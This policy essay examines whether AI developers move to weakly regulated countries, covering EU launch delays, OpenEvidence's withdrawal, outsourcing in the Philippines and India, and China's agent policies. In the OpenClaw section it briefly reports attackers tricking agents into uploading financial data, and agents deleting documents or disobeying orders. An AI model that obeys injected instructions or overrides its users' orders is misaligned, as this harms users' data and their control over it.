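In *Offshore*, an essay for the legal site Lawfare, Nussbaum (2023) expects AI to follow the pattern of offshore finance, in which owners hide money behind chains of companies in different countries. Nussbaum imagines a firm that wants to sell election misinformation to a party in a neighbouring country, although the law in its own country forbids this. A holding company in Bermuda runs a model licensed from an Irish firm, using data from a country with little privacy law. It leases a data centre in Brazil and sends the profits to Guernsey. Investigators would need help from several governments, each of which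 would see only part of the operation.

Nussbaum adds that shipowners register vessels in Panama and Liberia to avoid costly safety and labour rules, although a ship is much easier to track than a model. In 2023 the best AI systems mostly belonged to large firms with reputations to lose, and the essay predicted that smaller models would spread to less careful organisations. Open-weight models have since made the imagined scheme easier to set up, but the essay names no one who has done so.

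*The AI Governance Arbitrage*, an article from the United Nations University, argues that developers who find one country's safety audits too burdensome might move their work to a country with fewer restrictions, and that avoiding safety rules could become a competitive advantage. It names no developer that has moved. It also notes that large companies can afford lawyers for dozens of legal systems, while small ones often can't. Small companies may therefore have more reason to stay out of strict markets.

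Light rules are also different from weak capacity. People who hide money offshore need reliable courts there to stop others from taking it. *Which Countries Become Tax Havens?* (Dharmapala and Hines, 2009) found that well-governed countries are much more likely than badly governed ones to become tax havens. If AI companies went offshore for similar reasons, many would probably prefer a well-governed place like Guernsey to a country with frequent power cuts and unpredictable officials.

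### When leaving is cheaper than complying

*AI regulation* (Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, 2025) treats regulation as a game between governments and companies. A government decides whether to regulate. If it does, companies either comply or evade the rules. The government can respond to evasion with tougher enforcement or tolerate it. Companies can also leave the market.

A simplified version shows why enforcement matters so much. A company compares three amounts and picks the largest:

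- if it complies: profit − cost of complying
- if it ignores the law: profit − (chance of a penalty × size of the penalty)
- if it leaves: zero

Suppose three countries pass the same law on refund agents. The yearly figures are invented.

| | Large market, strong enforcement | Small market, strong enforcement | Small market, weak enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit before the law | $100 million | $5 million | $5 million |
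| Cost of complying | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Chance of a $50 million penalty | 50% | 50% | 2% |
| Result if it complies | $90 million | −$5 million | −$5 million |
| Result if it ignores the law | $75 million | −$20 million | $4 million |
| Best choice | Comply | Leave | Stay and ignore the law |

A company can withdraw its agent from a small country that enforces the law while still offering it in a small neighbouring country that doesn't. The weakly supervised country then has an agent that its neighbour has lost, even though nobody moved anything there. Lancieri and colleagues say this kind of evasion is likely where governments lack the technical capacity or political will to close loopholes.

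A threat to leave is more believable in a small market, because leaving the large one would cost the company $90 million a year. But regulators rarely know these figures, and a company has an incentive to exaggerate the cost of complying. In May 2023 Reuters reported that OpenAI's chief executive had said the company might leave the EU if the EU's rules were too strict. OpenAI stayed, and less than two years later it launched Operator there.

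Companies can also influence rules without leaving. Lancieri and colleagues argue that companies play governments off against each other, and that technology companies have captured Ireland's privacy regulator to prevent enforcement of EU data protection law. Ireland has the EU's highest score on Oxford Insights' governance pillar, so if they are right, a capable state can choose to be lenient. They cite the United States, which rescinded several safety and transparency requirements in January 2025, as an example of a government inviting AI companies to escape stricter rules.

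Strict rules can spread instead. If the company in the table could reuse its large-market version for $0.5 million per country, complying would leave it $4.5 million in each small country, more than it would make by ignoring the law. This is the "Brussels effect", in which companies adopt the strictest standard everywhere because separate versions cost too much. Apple switched to USB-C chargers worldwide after the EU required them.

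Lancieri and colleagues doubt that one country's strict AI rules will soon spread to others, because governments see AI as a matter of security and industrial policy. Cost is another reason for doubt. A company can follow a rule about chargers by making one design for every country at about the same cost. But if a law requires a person to check every large refund an AI agent issues, the company pays for each check, so it could keep the checks in Germany and switch them off elsewhere.

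### Does a race to deregulate pay?

Governments may loosen their rules because they fear losing companies or falling behind a rival. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that giving up safety rules to win an AI race is self-defeating, and calls this policy the "Regulation Sacrifice". The policy rests on the assumptions that a faster country will gain a lasting lead, that regulation greatly slows innovation, and that being ahead without safeguards makes a country safer.

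Abiri disputes each assumption. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months, so a country that permanently drops its rules may gain only a few months' lead. Good rules can reduce uncertainty and encourage investment. Because capabilities spread quickly, rivals and criminals soon get the same dangerous systems, and there are fewer safeguards everywhere.

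The argument concerns great powers, mainly the United States and China. A country that relaxes its rules to attract a data centre isn't trying to lead the world, so it may not care how long a technological lead lasts. But the competitive problem is similar. If Kenya loosened its rules and Uganda did the same, both would have weaker protection and neither would have gained much advantage over the other.

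That doesn't mean they would stop. Kenya might still lose investment if it alone kept strict rules, so each government could act sensibly and both could still end up worse off. If Abiri is right that investment flows towards regulated markets, this is less of a concern, but strictly regulated markets also tend to be rich, so investors may be going there for the customers despite the rules.

### What companies have held back from Europe

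Delayed launches are better documented than company moves. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, compared with the United States. Meta had the highest rate, at about 26% of its releases in the EU.

GovAI found 68 cases of delay or non-release and tentatively attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation. Data protection law seems to have been the main regulatory cause, especially where companies wanted to train models on personal data. The researchers found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed anything. However, the Act's rules for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the study period, and the EU could not yet enforce them.

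Britain and the EU have broadly similar data protection laws. GovAI thinks the EU had more delays because its regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. This fits the invented example, since companies care less about the text of a law than about the chance of a penalty. A country that copied the EU's law but couldn't enforce it would probably get new models without much delay.

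Delays have also become rarer. The EU has had to wait only once for the model that ranked highest on a broad capability index, when Anthropic released the web version of Claude 3 Opus there 71 days late. European programmers could still connect the model to their own software as soon as American ones could. From January to May 2026, none of the four companies delayed or withheld a publicly released model in the EU or Britain.

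These figures cover models, not agents. OpenAI launched its Operator agent first in the United States. In February 2025 the company said Operator was available in most regions where ChatGPT operates but not yet in the EU, Switzerland, Norway, Liechtenstein or Iceland, according to the news site Verdict. That July, OpenAI's next agent was also unavailable in the European Economic Area and Switzerland because of compliance and infrastructure work, according to The Bridge Chronicle's *OpenAI Finally Rolling Out ChatGPT Agent for Eligible Users After Week-Long Delay* (2025). The EU's AI Act doesn't bind Switzerland, so it can't be the whole explanation for these delays.

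OpenAI has also held back a health product. *ChatGPT Health* (Pye, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the app, which gives advice based on patients' records, would not launch in Britain or the EU until the company had dealt with additional compliance measures. It was already available in the United States.

When a company launches everywhere except Europe, countries with weak oversight get the product early without doing anything to attract it. For example, India had Operator three weeks before Germany. But Operator cost $200 a month, or 100 hours' pay for a clerk earning $2 an hour, so probably few Indian firms used it in that time.

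### OpenEvidence leaves Europe and expands in Africa

The case that looks most like the feared move to places with lighter rules is OpenEvidence, an American company whose AI system answers doctors' questions using medical research. It withdrew from the EU and Britain in April 2026, according to Telecare Aware's *OpenEvidence app access terminated in the UK and EU*. In its notice, reproduced in the Spanish-language article *OpenEvidence*, the company blamed "mounting regulatory uncertainty" about AI systems and mentioned the AI Act among other rules.

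Five months later, OpenEvidence and Anthropic announced a free version for clinicians in dozens of poorer countries, including Uganda, Angola, Sudan, Haiti and Mongolia. Anthropic provides the underlying technology, and OpenEvidence adapts the service to local conditions (International Business Times, *Anthropic Is Taking Medical AI Global With a New Partnership*, 2026). A separate project with the American hospital system Penn Medicine also aims to widen access abroad (Landi, *OpenEvidence partners with Anthropic, Penn Medicine to expand physician access to AI*, 2026).

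Doctors in Germany had lost access to OpenEvidence when doctors in Sudan were about to get it for free. But the company had started a pilot with 45 doctors and nurses in Rwanda in autumn 2025, before it left Europe, so the dates don't support the conclusion that it swapped strict regulators for weak ones. Resolve to Save Lives' *45 Rwandan Clinicians Are Helping Shape Medical AI for Low-Resource Setting* attributes the product's earlier absence from much of Africa to infrastructure and market conditions. Rwanda's national health agency was a partner in the pilot, and the clinicians reported where the tool's answers fell short. An answer would be of little use in Rwanda, for example, if it recommended a drug sold only in the United States.

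OpenEvidence's main market is also still the United States. Before the company left Europe, more than 700,000 US health professionals used its product, twice as many as in the rest of the world. Hughes (2026), in *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*, reported in December that it was offering US hospitals free deployments across their whole systems. The African expansion may be partly philanthropy and partly a bid for future customers, but the company doesn't need it to replace European revenue, whereas a manufacturer that moves a factory out of a country needs a new site.

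(It isn't certain that OpenEvidence is still absent from all of Europe. International Business Times wrote in September that the product was already free to clinicians in the United States and Europe. The company may have returned, the article may mean European countries outside the EU, or it may be wrong.)

OpenEvidence gives advice and leaves decisions to clinicians, so it isn't an agent in the sense used here. The case still matters because the result can be worrying even if the motive is innocent. Sudan's health authorities are probably much less able than Germany's to notice that a tool keeps giving the same bad advice, but a Sudanese doctor with no specialist to call may have more to gain from it.

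### What happened to polluting factories

Economists have long studied a similar fear about factories. The pollution haven hypothesis is that freer trade will move polluting industries from countries with strict environmental rules to countries with lax ones. A milder claim, the pollution haven effect, is that stricter rules cause some production to move, even if wages, transport and other costs still determine where most of it takes place.

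The milder claim has reasonable support. *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (Levinson and Taylor, 2008) examined US trade with Canada and Mexico in about 130 manufacturing industries between 1977 and 1986. Net imports rose most in the industries whose pollution-control costs had risen most. For the average industry, however, regulation accounted for only about a tenth of the total increase in trade.

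Hanna (2010), in *US Environmental Regulation and FDI*, compared multinational firms that were affected to different degrees by changes to the American Clean Air Act. The regulation led firms to increase their foreign assets by 5.3% and their foreign output by 9%, but heavily regulated firms did not favour developing countries when they expanded abroad.

A review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato, which Abiri cites, likewise concluded that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness and can encourage cleaner technology. *Footloose and Pollution-Free* (Ederington, Levinson and Minier, 2005) examined possible reasons for the small effects. For most industries, pollution control is a small part of total costs. If it accounts for 2% of a factory's costs, escaping the rules saves 2%, and worse roads or longer shipping could easily cost more. The industries with the highest pollution-control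 costs also tend to be the hardest to move. Most trade is between rich countries, whose rules are similar. The paper found stronger effects in trade between rich and developing countries.

These reasons do not all apply equally well to agents. An agent is far easier to move than a steelworks, so the difficulty of relocating does little to keep companies under stricter rules. Compliance could also make up a larger share of an agent's cost than of a factory's. In the earlier example of a disputed order, human review made up about 18% of the agent's cost at rich-country wages. If the law required that review and the firm would otherwise skip it, the firm would have a much stronger reason to avoid the law than most factory owners had. However, the firm could also comply at lower cost by hiring reviewers in a low-wage country.

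### Customers, long-reaching laws and reputations

A developer that moves to escape regulation usually still wants to sell to Americans and Europeans, who account for most of the measured use of agent tools. The EU wrote its AI Act to cover companies outside its borders, and fines for the worst offences can reach 7% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. A company that moved its engineers from Paris to Dubai but kept its French customers would still be subject to the Act. It would have to give up those customers to avoid the Act, so withholding a product from the EU is a more natural response than relocating.

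Hacker and colleagues call the few countries that can enforce their rules abroad "regulatory oligarchs". In smaller countries, honest local firms can help regulators by reporting competitors that ignore the law, since they don't want those competitors to gain an advantage. This works only if someone at the regulator can act on the complaint.

Reputation also restrains large companies, more than it does small ones without a known brand. A bank that uses an agent to reject loans unfairly in Lagos might have to answer for it in London, but only if someone in Lagos discovers the pattern and a newspaper or court takes it up.

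All of these restraints protect people in rich countries best. European law applies to an AI agent that handles refunds for German shoppers, even if it is run from Manila, but largely doesn't cover one that serves only Filipino shoppers. A company could therefore follow strict rules for foreign customers and much looser ones for customers at home.

### A push, but little sign of a pull

In an opinion piece for the FII Institute, two lawyers at DLA Piper, a firm that advises companies on AI, compare heavy local regulation to squeezing a balloon, because AI activity shrinks there and grows elsewhere. They cite a survey in which nearly 60% of developers in the EU and Britain reported launch delays and a third removed features to comply. The survey, GovAI's figures and OpenEvidence's withdrawal all support the idea that strict rules push companies away. But the lawyers see AI flourishing in the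 United States, the Gulf states and Asia, and several of those countries have plenty of money and officials.

There is much less evidence that weak oversight itself attracts companies. OpenAI launched Operator in the United States first, then in countries with strong and weak oversight at the same time. OpenEvidence entered Rwanda before it withdrew from Europe. Regulated American manufacturers expanded abroad but didn't favour developing countries. Strict enforcement seems to delay some products in Europe, usually without determining where else they go.

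This evidence comes mostly from large companies that announce their launches, and they have the most to lose from a scandal. A ten-person firm running an open-weight model from a rented server would not announce its launch. If such firms choose countries for their weak oversight, neither GovAI's dataset nor press coverage would probably show it. The case that weak oversight attracts companies would be stronger if agents regularly reached a country like Kenya before Singapore, and if the companies couldn't explain the order by wages, language or customers.

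## What is happening in the outsourcing industries of India and the Philippines?

Business process outsourcing means contracting work such as customer service and accounts to a supplier, often in a lower-wage country. A company that wants to use agents in Manila or Bengaluru may already have moved this work there years ago. The tasks are digital, the clients are mostly in rich countries, and a supplier may install an agent because a foreign client wants one. Power cuts and paper records are much smaller obstacles in these industries than in the rest of the economy. If agents reach any low-wage workers early, it should be these, so the two industries are the best available test. So far they are still hiring, and most of the AI that companies describe helps employees with calls rather than taking them.

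### Nearly two million jobs

The Philippine outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people and earned $40 billion in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), a column by the economist JC Punongbayan. Contact centres and related services made up 1.68 million of those jobs, about 60,000 (3.7%) more than a year earlier. The figures come from trade bodies, which have an interest in making the industry look healthy, though they have also published some less optimistic forecasts.

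In July 2026 the main trade body, the IT and Business Process Association of the Philippines (IBPAP), gave up its target of 2.5 million jobs by 2028. Newsbytes.PH's *IT-BPM roadmap puts AI skills, higher-value services at center of 2028 push* (2026) describes the two scenarios it now has. The last row below is revenue divided by employees.

| | 2025 | 2028, faster growth | 2028, slower growth |
|---|---|---|---|
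| Revenue | $40.3 billion | $50.5 billion | $43.3 billion |
| Employees | 1.89 million | 2.14 million | 1.85 million |
| Revenue per employee | $21,300 | $23,600 | $23,400 |

Revenue per employee rises by only about 10% over three years in either scenario. If IBPAP expected agents to take over much of the work, that figure should rise much faster, unless prices fell as quickly as costs. The lower target may also have little to do with AI. Punongbayan calculates that employment would have had to grow by 9.6% a year to reach the old target.

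There are signs of change, though. Revenue grew 0.6 percentage points faster than employment in 2025, and the gap is forecast to widen to 1.7 points in 2026. Ammachchi (2026), in *The Philippine Paradox*, attributes the gap mainly to automation and to clients paying for results instead of hours.

Outsourcing also employs only a small share of Philippine workers. According to People Matters' *Generative AI puts Philippines BPO jobs under pressure*, the International Labour Organization estimates that generative AI could affect 12.7 million workers in the Philippines, or more than one in four. That implies a workforce of at most 51 million, of which outsourcing employs about 4%. Even if every outsourcing employee worked with agents, the Philippines would still be far from mass deployment.

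### Would job losses show up here first?

Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment company Apollo, argues that if AI were displacing office workers on a large scale, job losses should appear first in the Philippines and India, because outsourcing employs so many people there. Rogelberg (2026) sets out his evidence in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*. Philippine call-centre employment nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, to two million. From 2021 to July 2026, unemployment fell from 9% to about 5% in the Philippines and from around 7% to 6% in India.

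Slok's explanation is the Jevons paradox, named after a nineteenth-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. If AI makes each customer conversation cheaper, companies may pay for so many more conversations that they need more staff.

The unemployment figures are weak evidence. If Philippine outsourcing lost a tenth of its jobs, 190,000 people would be out of work, about 0.4% of the country's workers, and an ordinary recovery could easily hide it. The comparison also starts in 2021, during the pandemic. The two million figure seems to cover the whole outsourcing and IT industry, not just call centres.

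The employment figures are better evidence, but they have more than one possible explanation. A study of more than 5,000 customer-support workers, led by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, found that an AI assistant let them resolve about 15% more issues an hour. An employer with the same number of issues would then need 13% fewer workers. For employment to grow by 3.7% in a year when every worker got such an assistant, the number of issues would have to grow by 19%. That might have happened, as Slok's argument requires, or the assistants may not have spread very far yet. The Straits Times column similarly argues that hiring might have been stronger without automation, and that industry totals can't show by how much.

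### Layoffs that don't look like layoffs

Few figures connect Philippine job losses to AI. *How AI is changing call centers in the Philippines* (2024) cites an IBPAP survey in which 8% of firms said they had reduced their workforce because of AI. The labour secretary at the time predicted that 300,000 jobs could go within five years and that AI might create 100,000 others. An ILO review published in June 2026 found that large-scale displacement remained limited internationally.

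Philippine figures could miss many job losses. Ammachchi writes that companies there rarely announce layoffs, because an announcement can attract regulators. They can instead put employees on "floating status", which suspends their work for up to six months without ending their employment. TTEC, an American outsourcing company, allegedly did this to at least 1,500 call-centre workers. Former employees told the labour department that they had lost their jobs because Verizon, the American phone company, had ended its contract.

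That complaint does not cite AI as a cause. But if an American client replaced a Manila contact centre with its own AI agent, the people in Manila would see only a lost contract. AI can also get too much blame. Paul Quintos, who studies the industry at the University of the Philippines, warns of "AI washing", in which companies blame AI for cuts they are making because demand is weak.

### India's large IT firms

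India's biggest outsourcing companies mostly write and maintain software, so their staff numbers reflect demand for coding more than for call centres. The five largest added 16,055 employees between April and September 2026, up from 3,097 in the same months of 2025, according to Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026). The earlier figure was low mainly because Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), the largest, had decided to lay off nearly 20,000 people. Dhruvaraj's *TCS adds 4,458 employees in Q2, on boards 10,000 freshers* (2026) reports that TCS's headcount has since grown for three quarters in a row, reaching 598,056 in September.

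Quarterly figures can exaggerate the recovery. HCLTech added 6,450 employees in the September quarter, its largest quarterly increase in four years, and reached a record total of 230,339. Its stock exchange filing, summarised in IANS's *HCLTech adds 6,450 employees in Q2, highest quarterly hiring in 16 quarters* (2026), also shows that it lost 3,292 employees in the previous quarter. Over the full year, its workforce grew by 1.6%.

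The total also obscures the loss of mid-career staff. Neeti Sharma, who runs the staffing company TeamLease Digital, told Business Standard that firms are letting go of more people with five to twelve years' experience than they replace. The losses are in software maintenance, manual testing and basic technical support, where AI reduces routine work. Hiring in AI, cloud computing, cybersecurity and specialised engineering is growing by about 16% a year, while overall IT hiring has fallen by 3%.

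Indian analysts disagree about whether revenue still depends on headcount. Nasscom, the industry's trade body, says the two are separating. It also says AI is narrowing the advantage of cheap labour and putting contact centres under structural pressure, according to Times of Oman's *AI may shrink traditional IT maintenance, call centre markets* (2026). Gaurav Vasu of the research company UnearthInsight sees headcount growing by 3–4% and revenue by 2–4%, a relationship he calls "largely still linear". By his figures, the separation has barely begun. Prices may change first. The ratings agency Crisil says clients are already renegotiating contracts because of AI, according to IANS's *India's IT services sector growth to remain muted in 2 fiscals* (2026).

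### Do the agents work alone, and where?

IBPAP's president says that more than two thirds of its member companies are running AI pilots. That figure doesn't show how many cases AI agents complete without human help. An older IBPAP survey of 60 companies, reported in Context's *Lacking job security, Filipino call centre workers face AI threat*, found that 10% had fully implemented AI of some kind.

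Descriptions of outsourcing work suggest that agents do little of it alone. Martinez, in *BPO industry leads agentic AI adoption in PHL*, interviewed an IBM executive who called outsourcing companies the Philippines' leaders in using agents. His examples were software that identifies what a caller wants and software that summarises the conversation. IBM sells these systems and has reason to exaggerate what they can do, so these modest examples are fairly convincing evidence that agents' role is limited. He also said that cost and a lack of trust were holding back adoption.

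Renzo Bahala, who answers calls for an American credit card company, has an AI "co-pilot" that finds the caller's details and suggests replies. He used to take 30 calls in an eight-hour shift and now takes that many before lunch. The software also scores his tone and how quickly he solves problems.

Low wages are probably one reason Bahala still has a job. Rogelberg puts call-centre pay at $243 to $1,948 a month in the Philippines, or very roughly $1.50 to $12 an hour, and $2,866 a month in the United States, or about $18 an hour. Much of the Philippine range is below $10 an hour, the wage at which the AI agent in the earlier example of a disputed order began to save money.

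The computers that run these agents are often in another country. The IBM executive said that many customers build agents on large models hosted by cloud providers. An agent managed by a supplier in Manila is still a Philippine deployment, wherever it runs.

The American client might instead run its own agent and send Manila only the calls that the agent can't finish. That would be an American deployment, although callers might not notice any difference. The staff in Manila would see only the calls that the agent passed on, not those it had handled confidently but wrongly.

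### Could agents bring the work home?

Companies sent this work abroad because wages there are lower, but an agent costs about the same anywhere. If an American company employs 100 people in Manila at $800 a month each instead of paying Americans $2,866, it saves $206,600 a month. If an agent then takes over 80 of those jobs, keeping the other 20 in Manila saves only $41,320 a month, which may no longer justify managing an overseas supplier.

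Nasscom says some clients have begun to take selected work back in-house. But AI can also give companies more reason to keep work abroad. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, points out that companies can trade labour between countries more easily when software helps with language. Suppliers in Manila could also move into harder work, including supervising automated systems.

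American policy may determine what happens to these industries before AI does. The Federal Communications Commission's *Improving Customer Service and Protecting Consumers Through Onshoring* (2026) proposes to limit the share of customer calls that phone, cable and satellite companies can handle abroad, and invites comment on a 30% cap. Calls about passwords, bank details and similar information would have to stay in the United States, and customers could ask for a transfer to an American call centre.

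A phone company could meet that cap by hiring Americans or by having an AI agent in the United States answer the calls, so a rule meant to protect American jobs might speed up the use of agents. A bill in Congress, the Keep Call Centers in America Act, would make using AI agents less attractive. It would require companies to tell customers at the start that they were dealing with AI and to transfer them to a person in the United States on request, according to the Office of Senator Gallego's *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025 Section by Section* (2025). Neither measure was in force in November 2026, though Punongbayan thinks the mere prospect of them could make clients postpone expansion in the Philippines.

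### An agent closes the wrong accounts

If the work moved back to the United States and agents did it, American regulators could supervise them directly, but while the work is in Manila, supervision has to pass through several companies.

Suppose an American phone company pays a Manila contact centre to handle customers' requests to change their contracts. The centre uses an agent built on a Californian developer's model. The agent processes 20,000 requests a day and misreads one in 400 as a cancellation, so it wrongly closes 50 accounts a day.

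Customers notice first because their phones stop working. When they call back, an employee in Manila reopens the account. If 500 employees share these calls, each gets one about every ten days, so each case looks like bad luck. An employee like Bahala, who has to finish each call within five to seven minutes, has little time to investigate.

The contact centre could find the pattern by checking a sample. If it checks 200 random requests a day, the chance of catching at least one wrong closure is:

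1 − (1 − 1/400)²⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

Reviewers who read only the conversations may find none of these cases, and those who find one may treat it as a one-off. After two weeks, 700 customers have lost their service. If the client pays per resolved request, the contact centre has been paid for all 700.

The phone company can see the damage best because it can compare cancellations with complaints, but it may not do so until the numbers are large. The developer probably sees less of the damage.

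Liability is clearest for the American phone company, because the US Communications Act treats what a contractor does for it as the company's own act. The company couldn't avoid liability simply by blaming a contact centre in Manila. Whether it could recover the money it paid from the contact centre, and the contact centre from the developer, would depend on their contracts.

The Federal Communications Commission could demand records from the phone company, and it has already acted against companies that failed to stop foreign call-centre staff from misusing customer data. It has much less power over a supplier in Manila, so the phone company would need a contract that gave it the agent's logs, and the contact centre might need a similar one with whoever hosts the agent. If the client were a bank, American bank regulators could go further, because the Bank Service Company Act lets them examine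 outsourced work as if the bank did it itself. They would still need cooperation to inspect an office in Manila.

Philippine officials could visit that office, but they have little authority over the data. The country's Data Privacy Act of 2012 largely excludes data lawfully collected from residents of other countries and processed in the Philippines. India's data protection act of 2023 has a similar exemption for work under foreign contracts. Suppliers in both countries must still keep the data secure, but that duty doesn't cover mistakes such as an agent closing the wrong account.

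The American proposal would only partly fill this gap. Phone companies would report how many calls they handled abroad, how well the staff spoke English, how long customers waited and how many calls dropped. This information would not reveal that an account had been wrongly closed, but the commission also wants to track complaints about call centres more efficiently, which might reveal such mistakes.

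If the same contact centre sold its agent to a Philippine phone company, none of this American supervision would apply. The centre's experience with American customers would also make the agent easier to sell.

### Employment law and the people who might speak up

Philippine law protects employees who lose their jobs to an AI agent more than those who have to work with one. The Labor Code lets a company dismiss employees because it has installed labour-saving devices, but the company must give them and the labour department a month's notice and pay compensation that rises with length of service. Labour organisations told People Matters that the law gives little guidance on introducing AI or consulting staff about it.

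India's Industrial Relations Code requires employers to give notice before changing their methods in ways likely to cost workers their jobs. The code doesn't cover managers, and employers and unions dispute which IT employees count as workers. When TCS announced its layoffs in 2025, the Nascent Information Technology Employees Senate, a group for IT staff, called them illegal and asked the labour ministry to step in.

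Few Philippine outsourcing workers belong to a union. Mylene Cabalona, who leads the BPO Industry Employees' Network, told Context that the government seems to want to keep it that way to attract investors. Her group supports a proposed Magna Carta for BPO Workers, which would set a living wage for new staff. Unions say the measure would also close the floating-status loophole.

Cabalona says that suppliers dismiss workers when a client no longer wants them. The employees who reopen wrongly closed accounts are among the few people who could notice the agent's mistake early, but they would have to report it to an employer that can dismiss them as soon as the client complains.

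## What happens when a government pushes agents from above?

Suppliers in Manila and Bengaluru adopt agents at the pace their costs and clients allow. The governments of China and the United Arab Emirates want to go faster. China's target is for smart devices and agents to spread through most of its economy by 2027, and the Emirates' target is for agents to take part in half of the government's work by 2028. These cases are useful because both governments have the money and engineers to supervise agents but also badly want them to spread.

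### A target that phones could meet

China's cabinet, the State Council, published its "AI Plus" plan in August 2025 to bring AI into science, industry, consumption, welfare and government (State Council, 2025). The target is for the "penetration rate" of new smart terminals and agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

China's 2027 target combines agents with smart terminals, which include AI-powered phones and computers, connected cars, robots, home devices and wearables. It doesn't specify whether the percentage refers to people, firms or devices. Officials could arguably declare the target met if three quarters of Chinese adults bought an AI phone and nobody used an agent.

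The plan names software, finance, law, transport, logistics and trade as areas for agents, along with jobs that are dangerous or hard to fill. It also calls for AI to handle government paperwork from start to finish and to help run public tenders, though in a "safe, steady, and orderly fashion". It would use public funding and procurement to support adoption.

One clause calls for management systems that tolerate trial and error. Such a system could make managers more willing to admit that an agent had failed, or less careful about deploying it.

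### The rush to OpenClaw

The first big wave of agents in China came from abroad. Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw, the agent that Singapore's officials warned users about, in November 2025. Gordon (2026) explains in *‘Raise a lobster’* that the user picks a separate model, and OpenClaw supplies instructions for breaking a goal into steps, connections to tools such as email and calendars, and a memory of what the agent has already done. It runs on the user's own computer and can answer messages or make reservations.

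On a Friday in March 2026, nearly 1,000 people queued outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen to have its engineers install OpenClaw on their laptops. Others paid about 500 yuan ($72) for an installer to visit their home, and installers also charged to remove the software. *China’s platform economy is an AI deployment engine*, an article from the American think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that one Beijing programmer's sideline grew to more than 100 employees and 7,000 orders within weeks.

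Beijing had not planned this. Chinese technology companies promoted OpenClaw partly because agents use a lot of computing power, which those companies sell. Tencent and Alibaba also own payment, messaging and shopping services, so they could connect an agent to all of these, while an American user would have to link products from several rival companies. Steinberger told Bloomberg that some American companies might fire an employee for using OpenClaw, while many Chinese companies might fire one for not using it.

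Local governments then added money. Shenzhen's Longgang district offered up to 10 million yuan ($1.4 million) to "one-person companies", and the city of Wuxi offered up to 5 million yuan for uses of OpenClaw in robotics and industry. CFR links these offers to competition among local governments to show support for the technologies Beijing favours.

The central government was more nervous, and on 11 March it warned state-run enterprises and agencies not to install OpenClaw on office computers, according to *China’s OpenClaw frenzy tests Xi’s approach to regulate AI*, a Bloomberg report in The Star. OpenClaw needs unusually broad access to private data and can communicate with the outside world. Attackers had tricked OpenClaw agents into uploading financial information, and Chinese users reported that agents had deleted documents or disobeyed orders.

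A start-up in Shenzhen could therefore apply for local public money to build on software that the central government was telling state firms in the same city to avoid. The two policies don't necessarily contradict each other, since a ministry has more to lose from a leak than a one-person company does.

Officials reacted quickly. China's cyber emergency team published a safety guide for users, developers and companies, the industry ministry issued advisories, and a research institute under the ministry announced that it would start testing agents' trustworthiness in late March. Even so, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China told Bloomberg that adoption was outpacing the regulators. No rule at the time settled who was responsible for an agent's actions. Bloomberg learned of the warning to state firms from unnamed people, so outsiders could not easily check its contents or whether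 anyone obeyed it.

The craze was smaller than the queues suggest. The security company SecurityScorecard counted 85,000 active copies of OpenClaw in China in mid-March and 48,900 in the United States. CFR describes Chinese use as nearly double American use, but China has more than four times as many workers, so use per worker was about two and a half times as high in the United States. China's total comes to about one copy for every 8,000 workers. SecurityScorecard may have missed many installations, but its count would have to be more than a thousand times too low for OpenClaw alone to have reached a fifth of China's workers.

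### What the May guidelines ask for

On 8 May 2026 three agencies jointly issued national guidelines on agents. They were the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, the National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy, and the industry ministry. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) summarises four areas of action:

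- technical infrastructure, standards and protocols
- safety and security
- 19 kinds of use, from scientific research to "social governance"
- cooperation within the industry and wider promotion of agents

Only one of the four is mainly about safety. The guidelines implement AI Plus, so they are meant to increase the use of agents as well as make it more orderly.

The government describes its safeguards in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026). An official says that agents' autonomy and wide permissions bring risks of privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control. In response, the official calls for pursuing development and security together, setting "red lines" that agents must not cross, and building in controls from research through to deployment and marketing.

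The guidelines also cover who makes decisions. Pan Helin, a member of an industry ministry expert committee, told the state newspaper Global Times that users must always keep the right to know what an agent decides and to veto it. *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) reports his view that the guidelines are the first national document to set this limit on agents' decisions.

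If a shop is the user of a refund agent, a right to veto the agent's decisions could let the shop stop a refund it thought was wrong. The right would do much less for a customer whose refund the agent refused, unless the customer also counted as a user. Using a veto also takes time, and a shop that lets an agent settle thousands of refunds a day has chosen not to review most of them.

The guidelines probably don't bind companies as a law would. They are formally called "implementation opinions", a form Chinese ministries generally use to set policy and direct lower officials. Xinhua's summary mentions no fines, and CFR describes the measures as encouraging safe deployment. Still, few Chinese companies would want to defy three agencies whose goodwill they need. China has no general AI law, but companies must follow binding rules on narrower subjects. It has regulated recommendation algorithms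 and deepfakes since 2022, and in 2025 it became the first country to require labels on AI-generated content.

### The July rules on human-like chatbots

A separate set of rules, which came into force on 15 July, covers "personified interactive services" rather than agents as such. These are AI services that behave like a person, such as a virtual companion. Platforms must guard against addiction, verify the identity of minors and review content strictly.

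ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, two of China's main AI services, announced on the same day that they would close their personalised "agents". Some users complained about losing long-term companions, which suggests that many of these agents were characters to talk to. Doubao cited a product adjustment, and an observer quoted by Ma and Zhang thought compliance and poor commercial prospects had played a part. The closures did not mean that ByteDance was retreating from agents that carry out tasks, since it had launched a paid version of Doubao with agent features in June.

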